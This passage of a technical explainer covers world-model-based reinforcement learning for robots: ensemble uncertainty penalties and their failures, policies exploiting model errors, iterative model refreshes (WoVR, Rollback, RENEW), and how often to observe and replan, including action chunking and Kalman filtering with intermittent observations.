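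Chen and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real G1 robot, putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. In 40 attempts per method, the original policy succeeded 27 times, the rival method 29 times and HaWMPO 32 times. HaWMPO's three extra successes over the rival could easily be luck, and they call the evidence preliminary.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

The penalty doesn't help if a door that was open throughout the records is now locked. The five networks all predict that the door is open, so u is close to zero and no value of λ makes the robot take another route.

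Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, measured a failure of this kind on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block. They trained three networks to predict a compressed summary of the next camera image, then made the floor slippery partway through, so the block kept sliding after each push. Errors in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times their usual size, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its usual level. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal rollouts, went off in 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

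The networks did not use the evidence of the change, although each received three recent frames, enough to show the block sliding. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the past frames with copies of the current one, which removes all motion, the predictions hardly changed. On the normal floor the block moves only while the robot pushes it, so training did little to make the networks use its motion. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because evidence of a change cannot make the networks' predictions disagree if none of the networks uses it.

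They have not tested that conclusion with a more varied ensemble, and the study covers one task and three lightly trained networks. But the fully trained public model's predictions also failed to account for the block's motion. The problem is worse inside an imagined rollout, where no new frames arrive, so the networks predict exactly what they would have predicted on the old floor and the penalty is the same.

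Disagreement is more useful when the world stays as it was in training. Its rank correlation with the error in the block's position was 0.56 one step ahead, but only 0.22 by 15 imagined steps. The choice of actions also matters. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error of 0.68 when a policy for the task chose the actions, and 0.03 when the actions were random.

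*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem in the type of latent model that Dreamer made popular. Rollouts that start in unfamiliar states drift back towards familiar ones, even when the real environment does not. Disagreement shrinks while the true error stays high, and if the familiar states are rewarding, the agent overestimates its return. Under a MOReL-style threshold, such a rollout would appear to become safer. Berger and colleagues present the visual part of their evidence as observation rather than proof. Khan and Šiljak did not find the same drift in their model, where disagreement kept growing for 50 steps but became a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

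An engineer who relies on a penalty should therefore test u at the depth where the penalty applies, with actions from the current policy and with some deliberate changes to the environment, because a good one-step score on held-out records does not show how well u works under any of these conditions.

### Exploiting the detector

A trained detector also makes errors, and optimisation can exploit them. Training pushes the policy towards rollouts with a high reward after the penalty. These can come from good plans, or from bad plans that both the world model and the detector misjudge. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to the detector's errors as well as the model's.

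The risk grows as the policy changes, because its rollouts become less like those the detector was trained on. Chen and colleagues trained their detector separately from the world model, and their test on 50 clips does not show whether it remained accurate as the policy improved. Zhao and colleagues reduce the risk by training the evaluator alongside the agent, on the targets the planner's model currently proposes. In either case, the rollouts to check are those with the highest adjusted reward. Running their actions in the real environment, or in a trusted simulator, shows whether the detector should have rejected them.

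### The cost of pessimism

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty can keep an agent from good actions it has never seen. A slot-machine example from Ni and colleagues, a *two-armed bandit*, shows how much reward the agent can lose this way. The familiar machine, or arm, pays out half the time. When an ensemble was trained only on records of that arm, its members' predictions differed about ten times as much for the unseen arm as for the familiar one.

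Suppose the unseen arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and the two are equally likely. Both arms are then worth 0.5 on average, but u is 0.3 for the unseen arm and perhaps 0.03 for the familiar one. With λ = 1, the penalised values are 0.20 and 0.47, so the agent always pulls the familiar arm. It wins about 50 times in 100 plays, even when the unseen arm would have won 80 times.

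A Bayesian agent such as NEUBAY averages over the possible worlds that fit the records, whereas a strongly pessimistic agent prepares for the worst of them. Suppose the Bayesian agent pulls the unseen arm ten times and then keeps to the better arm. Ten pulls are nearly always enough to tell 0.2 from 0.8. If the unseen arm is bad, the agent ends with about 47 wins, 3 fewer than if it had never tried that arm. If the unseen arm is good, it ends with about 80, which is 30 more.

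The same pattern appears in larger tasks, though less cleanly. When Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY, the average score on 12 simulated walking and running datasets stayed near 80 up to λ = 0.2, then fell to 73 at λ = 1 and 57 at λ = 5. Heavy penalties made results significantly worse on six of the eight datasets of poor behaviour. But on the Hopper dataset of random behaviour, a penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2, so poor data alone is not a reason to drop the penalty.

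The Bayesian argument also depends on the ensemble's networks disagreeing about actions the data don't cover. If every network wrongly predicted that the unseen arm returns 0.2, the Bayesian agent would avoid it too. And the agent has to be able to recover if the experiment goes badly. Pulling a bad arm loses a fraction of a win, but a robot that tries an unfamiliar staircase may fall down it. Where one mistake can end the trial, it is better to keep the penalty and accept that the agent will miss some good actions.

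## Correcting the model with new observations

A penalty that keeps the delivery robot away from a door that might not open also keeps the robot from finding out. If the robot can safely try the handle, one attempt will show whether the door opens on that trip. Retraining the model on the record of the attempt also improves the plans for later trips.

### The repair loop

The engineer improves a policy inside the model, then runs it in the real environment. The engineer adds the recorded transitions to the training data, retrains the model, and continues training the policy in the new version. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which trains robot policies in a video model, describes this loop as inspired by Dyna. Dyna updated its model after every real step, but retraining a large video model takes a lot of compute, so robotics teams usually collect a batch of trials before retraining.

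The value of new data depends on which policy collects it. Suppose the robot's records cover 1,000 trips, and the old policy tried the fire door on one trip in 500. Another 1,000 trips under the old policy would add about two attempts at the door, and most of the trips would repeat what the model already predicts well. A policy that exploits the model's error about the door goes there on every trip, so ten trips would add ten attempts, each testing the prediction that misled the planner.

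The new records also contain failures. *VLAW* (2026) notes that robot world models tend to be over-optimistic because successful demonstrations dominate their training data. Its method runs the policy on a real robot and fine-tunes the world model on both the successes and the failures. The original data are included in the fine-tuning so that the model does not overfit to a few recent trials.

A policy that trains in a frozen model keeps moving away from the data the model learned from. No real outcomes correct the model when it overrates an action, so each policy update builds on earlier mistakes. Real improvement also takes the policy into unfamiliar states, as *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. The first model in that paper learned from expert data, which included few of the contacts that a learning policy produces when it fails or succeeds in new ways. Such a model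 might predict that a wooden block stays upright when it would really topple, and training would then reward the move that knocks it over.

### The box that moved by itself

*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) used the loop on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The policy learned entirely inside a video world model, without imitating demonstrations. The world model had learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot.

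The policy exploited errors in the world model in at least two ways. In one imagined rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

Amigo and colleagues ran the policies that had exploited the model on the real robot, then fine-tuned the model on the play data and all the new recordings. They did this seven times, collecting between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total, about a fifth of the final training data. In the rollouts they show from the fine-tuned model, the box no longer moves by itself.

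The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, and a policy trained to imitate demonstrations did so in 7. Amigo and colleagues give no success rate from before the patches, so it is unclear how much of the final result came from the 4.4 hours. The learning method also mattered. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, lifted the box in only 1 of 10 attempts.

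### WoVR: one refresh and better starting points

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, measured what new data add. They started with a vision-language-action model trained on one demonstration per task and tested it on four sets of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulator that stands in for the real environment.

In one study, researchers ran the starting policy for 1,500 trajectories on each set of tasks and trained a video model on the results. The policy then practised in that model. Next, the researchers ran the improved policy for 1,000 more trajectories, refined the model on the old and new data together, and resumed training the policy.

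Jiang and colleagues also changed where imagined rollouts begin. A rollout from the start of a task has to predict the whole approach before the robot touches anything, and by then the predicted image may have drifted so far that a failed grasp looks like a success. WoVR therefore starts some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the starting policy usually fails. MBPO also starts from real states, but picks them at random. WoVR uses one such point, or *keyframe*, per task, which takes less work than choosing one for each trajectory.

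They compared WoVR with two methods that had the same budget of 2,500 trajectories per set. Online training used the trajectories to update the policy directly. WMPO, an earlier world-model method, trained one model on all of them and then left it fixed. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
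| Online training | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

The Long tasks need the longest rollouts, and WMPO gained nothing on them. A starting policy trained on the full set of demonstrations left less room to improve, and WoVR raised its average from 88.1% to 96.0%, compared with 92.4% for WMPO. WoVR also outperformed WMPO on real robot arms, with 90 attempts per method on each arm. On a Franka arm, WoVR raised success from 51% to 80%, while WMPO reached 64%. On a less precise AgileX arm, WoVR raised it from 16% to 29%, while WMPO reached 19%.

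To separate the effects of the new data and the keyframes, Jiang and colleagues trained reduced versions on two of the four sets.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| 1,500 old-policy trajectories | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 2,500 old-policy trajectories | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| 1,500 old and 1,000 new, without keyframes | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
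| 1,500 old and 1,000 new, with keyframes | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

Another 1,000 trajectories from the old policy raised the average by 1.7 points, while the same number from the improved policy raised it by 6.7. Keyframes added 2.8 points. During training, imagined success had kept rising while real success lagged behind, but the gap narrowed after the refresh.

Most of the improvement, however, came before the refresh. Practice in a model trained only on the first 1,500 trajectories accounts for 26 of the 32.5 points. WMPO averaged 66.6% on these two sets, which means WoVR was already 11 points ahead with the same 2,500 old-policy trajectories and no refresh. So much of its advantage must come from other parts of the method, such as the video model, which keeps the first real frame in its input throughout a rollout. Removing this frame doubled a standard measure of image error, from 37 to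 74, in 512-frame rollouts on the Spatial tasks. The tests of the reduced versions leave out the Long tasks, where a refresh and better starting points might matter most.

### What WoVR+ changed

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to policies that use several cameras and to longer tasks. Its model predicts the views from the head and both wrists, and the system also updates the robot's joint positions, which the policy needs as input.

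WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. The policy outputs a block of actions at a time, and adding independent noise to each action makes the arm jitter, which the world model predicts badly. WoVR+ instead adds the same random offset to every action in a block. After 50 updates on a simulated bottle task, success was 93% with shared noise and 77% with independent noise. On a bell-pressing task, the difference was smaller, 92% to 89%.

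For long tasks, WoVR+ starts rollouts from a recorded entry point for each stage instead of from a single keyframe. Packing a phone takes about 700 steps in four stages, ending with closing the lid. Rollouts from the beginning of the task increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages, while rollouts from the recorded entry points gave estimates closer to the real success rates. Each stage also has its own reward for completion. The table shows successes in 20 real attempts at the whole task.

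| Training | Successes |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 6 |
| Rollouts from the beginning, reward for the whole task | 10 |
| Simplified version of WoVR's keyframes | 10 |
| Stage starts, sampled as often as full rollouts reach each stage | 4 |
| Stage starts, sampled equally | 15 |

Short rollouts alone were not enough. When the last stage got less practice, the robot reached it 18 times but completed it only 4 times. Equal sampling led to 15 successes and keyframes to 10, but with so few attempts the difference could be luck.

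On six other real-robot tasks, WoVR+ raised average success from 39.2% to 55.8%. This result supports the new model and training method, but it doesn't show whether updating the model with new observations helps, because Zhou and colleagues collected all 120 robot trials per task before training.

### How often to refresh the model

WoVR refreshed its model once, and the G1 team refreshed theirs seven times. Luo and colleagues went further, updating theirs repeatedly during eight hours of training with one robot. The robot kept running the latest policy while 48 graphics processors used the model to search for better actions and trained the policy. Each refresh took 400 training steps on the accumulated real data and 100 more to keep the model fast.

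On a ball-tossing task, the policy's success rate rose from 25.6% to 40.0% when the model was refreshed, but eight hours of imagined practice in a frozen model raised it only to 26.7%. The difference was smaller for pulling blocks from a wooden tower, at 69.3% with refreshes and 64.7% without, or about seven successes in 150 attempts.

They also replayed recorded actions from a curling game in both models. The frozen model's image error rose from 12.5 in the first quarter of a rollout to 23.7 in the last, while the refreshed model's rose from 10.5 to 14.5. But the refreshed model had trained on those episodes, so the comparison overstates its advantage on new ones. An engineer should keep some of the latest trajectories out of training to test each refresh.

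These experiments compare refreshing with not refreshing, so they do not show how often it is best to refresh. Frequent refreshes keep the model close to the current policy, but they need a steady supply of real trials, and somebody has to reset the scene after each one. Jiang and colleagues chose a single refresh partly to avoid that work. Frequent changes to the model can also make imagined results hard to compare. Luo and colleagues avoid this by using the same version of the model throughout each search.

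It makes sense to refresh the model when the gap between imagined and real success widens. The engineer can check for this by running a few real attempts at regular intervals. Ten attempts are enough to reveal a large gap, because a policy with a true success rate of 80% would succeed four times or fewer in less than 1% of ten-attempt tests. But it would succeed seven times or fewer in about a third of them, so a small gap takes many more attempts to confirm.

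The engineer should repeat the real attempts after each refresh of the model. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, recommends updating a policy only where the model has enough support, but warns that passing such a check does not show that real outcomes have improved. No number of rounds will produce a model that cannot be exploited, because almost every imperfect model ranks some policies wrongly. The engineer can stop when the remaining errors no longer reduce real return by much.

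### Running an exploiting policy on real equipment

The loop requires someone to run a policy they expect to fail. The G1's invisible force was a fairly safe error to test, because the real hand would stay away from the box. If the imagined hand had instead passed through the table, the same test would have driven the real arm into the table. Before a trial, the engineer should therefore watch the imagined rollouts with the highest reward and work out what the robot will hit, drop or fall from if the impossible part does not happen.

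Limiting the robot's actions reduces the damage. The G1 policy could change each joint target by at most 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees a second at ten steps a second, and the left arm stayed still on the real robot. Amigo and colleagues describe these limits as part of the control set-up rather than as a safety measure, but they also make it easier for a person to stop the robot in time.

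People can find some of a model's errors before any policy exploits them. Members of the same team used a headset and motion sensors to move the imagined robot around inside the model, looked for places where its predictions were poor, and then collected real data there. This is safer than running a policy that exploits the model, though a person may miss errors that an optimiser would find.

### Repairing the model from human judgements

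For some errors, even a careful trial is too dangerous or expensive. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) give the example of collecting driving data from near-accidents. They propose showing people pairs of imagined transitions and asking which is more realistic.

People must be asked which imagined future is more realistic, because if they judge task success, they may prefer the one with the error. In the paper's example, one imagined route through a maze reaches the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, and the other takes seven steps around it. The first looks like a better solution, but it is impossible.

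Training uses each answer to correct the model's probabilities. If the model gives transitions A and B the probabilities p_A and p_B, the predicted chance that a person picks A is p_A/(p_A + p_B). For example, if the model gives 0.3 to stopping at a wall and 0.6 to passing through it, the predicted chance that a person picks stopping is one third. When the person picks stopping, training raises its probability relative to that of passing through. RENEW selects questions mostly about states where an ensemble of models disagrees, to avoid wasting them on transitions the model already predicts well.

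In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 targeted answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of answers about randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 targeted answers improved the model, but the same number about random states made it worse.

In these tests, a program that knew the true dynamics, rather than a person, chose the more accurate transition each time, so the answers contained none of the mistakes that people would make. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but not whether an agent earned more real reward after the repair. Because RENEW relies on disagreement among the models, it will produce few questions about an error they all share.

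Preferences are a very inefficient substitute for ordinary data. To train a model from scratch, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded transitions. At five seconds per answer, a million answers would take nearly 1,400 hours, while a robot that acts ten times a second records 1,000 transitions in under two minutes. Repairing an existing model is more realistic, since 1,600 answers would take a little over two hours, but the study did not compare this with spending the same effort on new trials.

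If a trial is safe and the equipment is available, running the policy is therefore almost certainly cheaper than collecting preferences. Preferences are worth considering when a trial could injure someone or destroy the equipment and the error is plainly visible. Anyone can see that a box should not fly into a robot's hand, but few people could tell from a video whether it slid two centimetres too far. Correcting that kind of error still takes a measurement in the real environment.

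## Deciding how often to observe and replan while acting

Retraining the model helps the delivery robot on later trips, but on the current trip the robot has to use the model it has. It limits the harm from the model's errors by looking again and replanning. Each look takes time or other resources, so the robot also has to decide how long to act on old information.

### The cost of looking and the cost of waiting

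Suppose each observation costs c, and the expected loss per step grows by q for every step since the last observation. If the robot observes every k steps, the steps in each cycle lose 0, q, 2q and so on up to (k−1)q, an average of q(k−1)/2. Spreading the cost of one observation over k steps adds c/k. The average cost per step is therefore

c/k + q(k−1)/2,

which is lowest near k = √(2c/q). With c = 50 and q = 1, the robot should look every 10 steps. If looking becomes four times cheaper, the best interval halves.

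The penalty c includes any time the robot spends waiting. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Replan?*, measured 938 milliseconds for one query to a large robot policy. A robot that carries out 50 actions a second could have completed about 47 in that time. A software agent similarly loses time when it stops to reread a file. An engineer can estimate q by letting the robot carry out plans without looking and recording the loss at each step.

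The harm from a poorly chosen interval depends on how errors grow. In the table below, the loss is the expected squared error, and every step adds fresh random error with variance 1. In the middle column, the errors only add up. In the right-hand column, each step also makes the existing error 20% larger, as might happen with a two-wheeled balancing robot.

| Steps between observations | Average cost, errors add up | Average cost, errors also grow by 20% a step |
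|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 22 |
| 20 | 12 | 380 |

When errors only add up, halving or doubling the best interval between observations raises the penalty from 9.5 to 12. When errors also grow, the best interval is six steps. An engineer who is unsure of the growth rate should choose a shorter interval, because observing too rarely raises the penalty far more than observing too often.

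The formula assumes that the loss builds up evenly, but it may not. One look just before the fire door is more useful than seven in the corridor, because only the state of the lock could change the route.

### When observations arrive at random

A robot can't always choose when it observes. If its sensors report over a wireless network, some of the messages get lost. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied how much loss an estimator can tolerate. Their estimator is a Kalman filter, the standard method for combining predictions with noisy observations in a linear system. In the simplest case, the system has one variable, each step multiplies an existing error by a, and an observation arrives at each step with probability p. If a is greater than 1, the expected squared error stays bounded only when

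p > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.2, the threshold is about 31%. If observations arrive on 30% of steps, each additional missed observation makes a gap 0.7 times as likely but multiplies the squared error by 1.44. The product is 1.008, so longer gaps contribute more to the average squared error, which grows without bound. At 35%, the product is 0.936, so longer gaps contribute less and the average stays finite.

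Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the threshold is 36%. The estimation error grew dramatically when observations arrived on 30% of steps, but not when they arrived on 40%. In a system with several variables, applying the same formula to the fastest-growing error gives a minimum for the threshold, but the true threshold may be higher.

The threshold applies only to observations that arrive at random. A robot that observes at fixed intervals of 20 steps does so on only 5% of steps, but its error stays bounded because no gap is longer than 20 steps. The schedule is still poor, since an error can become 38 times larger between observations.

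The threshold also depends on how the engineer measures error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (Censi, 2009) showed that the expected absolute error stays bounded whenever the arrival rate p exceeds 1 − 1/|a|, which is 17% for a = 1.2. If observations arrive on 25% of steps, the average absolute error therefore stays bounded even though the average squared error grows without bound. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Kar, Sinopoli and Moura, 2009) proved that the filter's error variance settles into a fixed distribution at any arrival rate above zero, although that distribution has no finite mean below the critical rate.

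So the robot's behavior doesn't change abruptly at 31%. At 25%, its errors are usually modest and occasionally enormous. At any moment, there is a 5.6% chance that its last observation was at least ten steps ago, and an error present then will have grown at least sixfold. It is more practical for the engineer to work out how long a gap between observations the robot can survive, choose a rate that makes longer gaps rare, and have the robot stop safely when one occurs.

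### Robots that do better without looking

These calculations assume that a new observation always helps, but many robot policies trained to imitate people do worse when they observe more often. These policies predict a block of future actions, often called an *action chunk*, and carry out some of it before using a new observation.

In *PACE*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Its average success rate was 48.8% when it made a new observation after every 5 actions, 57.8% after every 25 and 53.4% after every 50. On the task of putting bottles in a dustbin, the rates were 0.3%, 79.3% and 70.8%, respectively.

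Pauses for computation can make frequent observation fail on a real robot, but they don't fully explain the benefit of executing actions in blocks, which also appears in simulators that wait for the policy. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* and add that the best robots controlled by reinforcement learning or model predictive control replan as fast as they can. The problem with frequent observation therefore seems specific to policies that learn by imitation.

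Predicting a long block of actions can help even if the robot executes little of it. Nie and colleagues trained policies to predict between 10 and 50 actions, but each policy executed only the first ten. Average success on six tasks rose from 57.2% to 77.9% as the predicted block grew longer. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in reinforcement learning. A network that estimates whether actions lead to a goal learned better from three actions at a time than from one, because a sequence carries more information about the goal. Neither result explains why executing more of the same block without a new observation should help.

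### Compounding errors or missing memory

One explanation is that errors have fewer chances to compound. When a policy trained on an expert's good runs makes a small mistake, it reaches a state the expert never visited. It is less reliable there, so its next mistake is larger. If it observes once every ten actions instead of every action, its mistakes affect its input a tenth as often.

Zhang and colleagues formalized this argument in 2025. They assume that when the robot carries out a fixed list of actions, the environment multiplies small deviations by at most a fixed factor ρ, less than 1, at each step. Under that assumption, executing long enough blocks of actions stops errors from compounding exponentially. If a deviation has to shrink to a tenth of its size before the policy observes again, the block needs 11 steps when ρ is 0.8 and 22 when ρ is 0.9.

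Zeng and colleagues argue that missing memory matters more. A person who pauses before inserting a table leg remembers how long the pause has lasted, but a policy that receives only the last two camera frames can't track this, because every moment of the pause looks the same. If the policy replans at every step, the robot may stay paused indefinitely. A predicted block of actions can include the end of the pause, so executing the whole block gets the robot past it.

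Zeng and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks: screwing a leg onto a table top, inserting a gear, pushing a T-shaped block, and doing four jobs in a kitchen. Each policy received two frames, predicted 15 actions, and executed between 1 and 15 of them before observing again. With human demonstrations, success on every task rose and then fell as the execution horizon grew. They then replaced the human with an automated expert whose choices depended only on information available to the policy. Success was now highest with an execution horizon of one action and fell almost steadily as the horizon grew.

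On the table task, the automated expert was also made to imitate some human habits, pausing for a hidden number of steps, up to 16, and repeating its alignment movements a hidden number of times. Intermediate horizons then became best again. The failures at short horizons also fit this explanation. The robot hovered over the table leg, repeating valid approach movements without grasping it. In the kitchen, it moved towards a light switch, changed course for a nearby knob and hit something.

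The two explanations call for different remedies. More demonstrations and practice at recovering from mistakes should make short horizons best if compounding errors are the main cause, while longer memory should do so if the main cause is missing memory.

Zeng and colleagues tried the first remedy on the table task. With only 100 demonstrations, even a policy that imitated the memoryless expert did best with a horizon of four actions, which supports the compounding-error account. As the number of demonstrations rose from 200 to 1,000, the preference for longer horizons weakened only slightly. They also ran three rounds of corrections, in which the expert took over just before each failure to demonstrate what to do. The corrections slightly favoured shorter horizons for the policy that imitated the memoryless expert, and made no noticeable difference for the one that imitated the expert with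 hidden habits.

Memory had a larger effect. With 200 human demonstrations, the best horizon on the table task fell from six actions with two frames of history to one or two actions with 16 or 20 frames. On the other three simulated tasks, replanning after every action was also best or nearly best once the history was long enough. Longer memory improved peak performance modestly. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with hidden habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy.

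The team also tried two tasks on a real two-armed robot, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. The table shows successes in 20 attempts.

| Task | Frames of history | 2 actions per look | 4 actions per look | 8 actions per look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 2 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Pill | 8 | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Pill | 12 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| Paper | 2 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
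| Paper | 8 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| Paper | 12 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

With two actions per observation, extending the history from two frames to eight raised the combined successes from 22 to 35 out of 40, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The best long-history setting beat the best short-history setting by only 35 to 31, which could be chance. Twelve frames did worse than eight. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the extra data a policy needs to learn from a longer history, so an engineer with few demonstrations can't rely on adding frames to improve results.

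These experiments make missing memory the better explanation for policies trained on at least a few hundred demonstrations. But the direct comparison between the two causes covers only one simulated task, and Zhang and colleagues found that blocks still helped on another task when the expert was deterministic and used no hidden information. Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for that result. Zhang and colleagues may have used too little training data, or discarding the expert's failed runs, about 30% of the total, may have made the remaining demonstrations depend on hidden information after all. Zeng and colleagues haven't tested either suggestion on that task.

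### What happens to an error after it enters

Both explanations concern how a policy's mistakes arise. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured what happens after a mistake in twelve simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to opening kitchen cabinets. At many thousands of states, Goyal added a small error to one action, usually as large as the policy's own typical error. The robot then carried out the rest of its actions without new observations, and Goyal compared its path with that of a run without the added error.

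Goyal classified an error as growing if it at least doubled over the next 24 steps of the fitted trend, and as shrinking if it at least halved, provided the result was clear across repeated runs. Depending on the task and the source of the states, errors grew in 3% to 31% of states and shrank in at most 5.5%. In the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify.

Most of the error growth happened early. When measured over eight steps instead of 24, errors grew in 40% to 85% of states. After the first few steps, the two paths usually separated more slowly but rarely came back together. A short block may therefore end while an error is still growing fast. Goyal suggests that a series of short blocks might expose the robot to this fast growth repeatedly, but the experiment injected only one error at a time, so it can't show whether that happens.

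In the ten tasks with an available trained policy, Goyal then let the policy replan at every step after the error. Replanning often stopped errors from clearly growing, but errors clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 states per task. Almost no states had an error that grew without replanning and shrank with it.

These results are evidence against the assumption that the environment absorbs small errors during a block. Some of the unclassified states might still satisfy it. For example, an error that shrinks by 2% a step falls by only 38% in 24 steps, too little for Goyal to count. But that error would take 114 steps to fall to a tenth of its size, far longer than the blocks these robots execute. Such slow shrinkage would therefore do little to explain why blocks help.

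The results are weaker evidence against replanning than they first appear. Stopping an error from growing is useful even if the error never shrinks. Goyal also measured the distance between the paths of different runs rather than success at the task, and two runs can succeed by different paths. The policies had learned from good demonstrations, with little or no practice at recovering from disturbances. Goyal recommends training policies on disturbed states paired with corrective actions.

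### When a new observation changes nothing

An observation can help only if the policy responds to it usefully. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two saved versions of the same policy on a real robot that picks a cube off a conveyor belt. The earlier version did best when it observed every 5 actions, with 71% success, and the later one when it observed every 15, with 67%. The later version had learned to move very little at the start of each block of actions. If it observed again after five actions, it saw almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start and never got past it.

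The interval formula can account for this if c includes any harm that replanning may do, such as restarting a pause or switching between two good routes. On the table task, observing carried no penalty, yet the best horizon with two frames of history was six actions. If loss grows steadily, that corresponds to an average harm of about 18q per replan. A longer history lets the policy continue what it was doing, which reduces the harm and shortens the best interval. An engineer who finds that a robot does better when it observes less often should therefore check what information the policy is failing to use before settling on long blocks of actions.

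When objects are moving, long blocks of actions are risky, but so is pausing to compute the next block. In the conveyor experiments with ten actions per observation, policies that stopped the robot to compute each new block succeeded in 20% of trials. Methods that computed the next block while the robot was still moving succeeded in 60% to 75%. Successive blocks also had to join smoothly. A method that produced its first actions sooner did no better than a slower one that matched each new block to the end of the last. Most of these comparisons rest on 15 to 45 trials, so only the large differences are informative.

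### Choosing the moment to look

A robot that observes at a fixed interval does so regardless of what it is doing. Xu and colleagues kept the interval at 50 actions and changed only the length of the first block, which shifted every later observation. On 50 simulated tasks, average success was 93.7% with the best first-block length for each task and 82.5% with the worst. Chance exaggerates this difference, because the best and worst are the highest and lowest of 50 measured rates for each task, which would differ even if timing had no effect.

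Better evidence comes from methods that choose when to observe during a run. PACE, the method of Nie and colleagues, bases this choice on the phase of the motion. Robot arms trained on demonstrations tend to slow down at transitions, such as just before a grasp. PACE finds the first marked dip in speed within a predicted block of actions, and the robot executes the actions up to that point before observing again. If there is no such dip, the robot executes the whole block. PACE uses recordings of the demonstrations to set how deep a dip must be.

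PACE raised average success on the 50 tasks to 64.2%, compared with 57.8% for the best of the three fixed horizons. To check whether timing was responsible, Nie and colleagues also ran six tasks with a fixed horizon equal to PACE's average on that task. PACE did better on all six, by 1.6 to 10.6 percentage points. But on opening a microwave, PACE succeeded 45% of the time, while executing all 50 actions of every block succeeded 60% of the time.

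Xu and colleagues train a small network to decide when a robot should stop executing a block of actions and observe again. They attach it to a policy that they leave unchanged. For each block, the network estimates the probability of continuing past 15 actions, then past 20, and so on up to 50. If all seven probabilities are 0.9, the robot executes the full block 48% of the time. The network learns by reinforcement from whether the task succeeds, with a bonus for using fewer queries than a fixed schedule would, because rewarding success alone would not discourage unnecessary queries. A success earns 1.42 with half as many queries as the fixed schedule and 0.82 with twice as many, while a failure earns nothing.

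Average success on the 50 tasks rose from 89.9% to 93.9%, with a different policy from the one Nie and colleagues used. On a real robot, success rose from 74% to 92% at grasping a bottle and from 44% to 84% at hanging up a mug. In the simulated tasks, the robot made slightly more queries per attempt with learned stopping, 5.6 instead of 5.4, but finished in fewer steps, so the estimated time fell from 10.4 to 10.2 seconds. Training requires the most resources. In simulation it used eight graphics processors and 256 parallel environments, and on the real robot it used 128 recorded attempts.

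A third group of methods uses the model's confidence. Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC) samples several blocks for the same observation and shortens execution where the predicted actions vary widely. AutoHorizon uses the policy's attention pattern, a measure of which inputs and actions influence one another. The table shows average success on the 50 simulated tasks. Nie and colleagues measured the results in the first three rows, and Xu and colleagues measured those in the last.

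| What triggers a look | Fixed horizon | Adaptive horizon | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip in planned speed (PACE) | 57.8% | 64.2% | About 0.06 ms per query, and demonstrations to set the threshold |
| Variation among sampled blocks (AAC) | 57.8% | 59.1% | 20 sampled blocks per query |
| Attention inside the policy (AutoHorizon) | 57.8% | 59.0% | Access to the policy's internal signals |
| Learned stopping | 89.9% | 93.9% | 2 ms per query, and reinforcement learning beforehand |

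The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because its policy was already much better and left less room for improvement. In both studies, confidence gives small gains at best. Xu and colleagues also tested AAC and AutoHorizon on their own policy. Neither performed nearly as well as learned stopping, and AAC's repeated sampling made it much slower.

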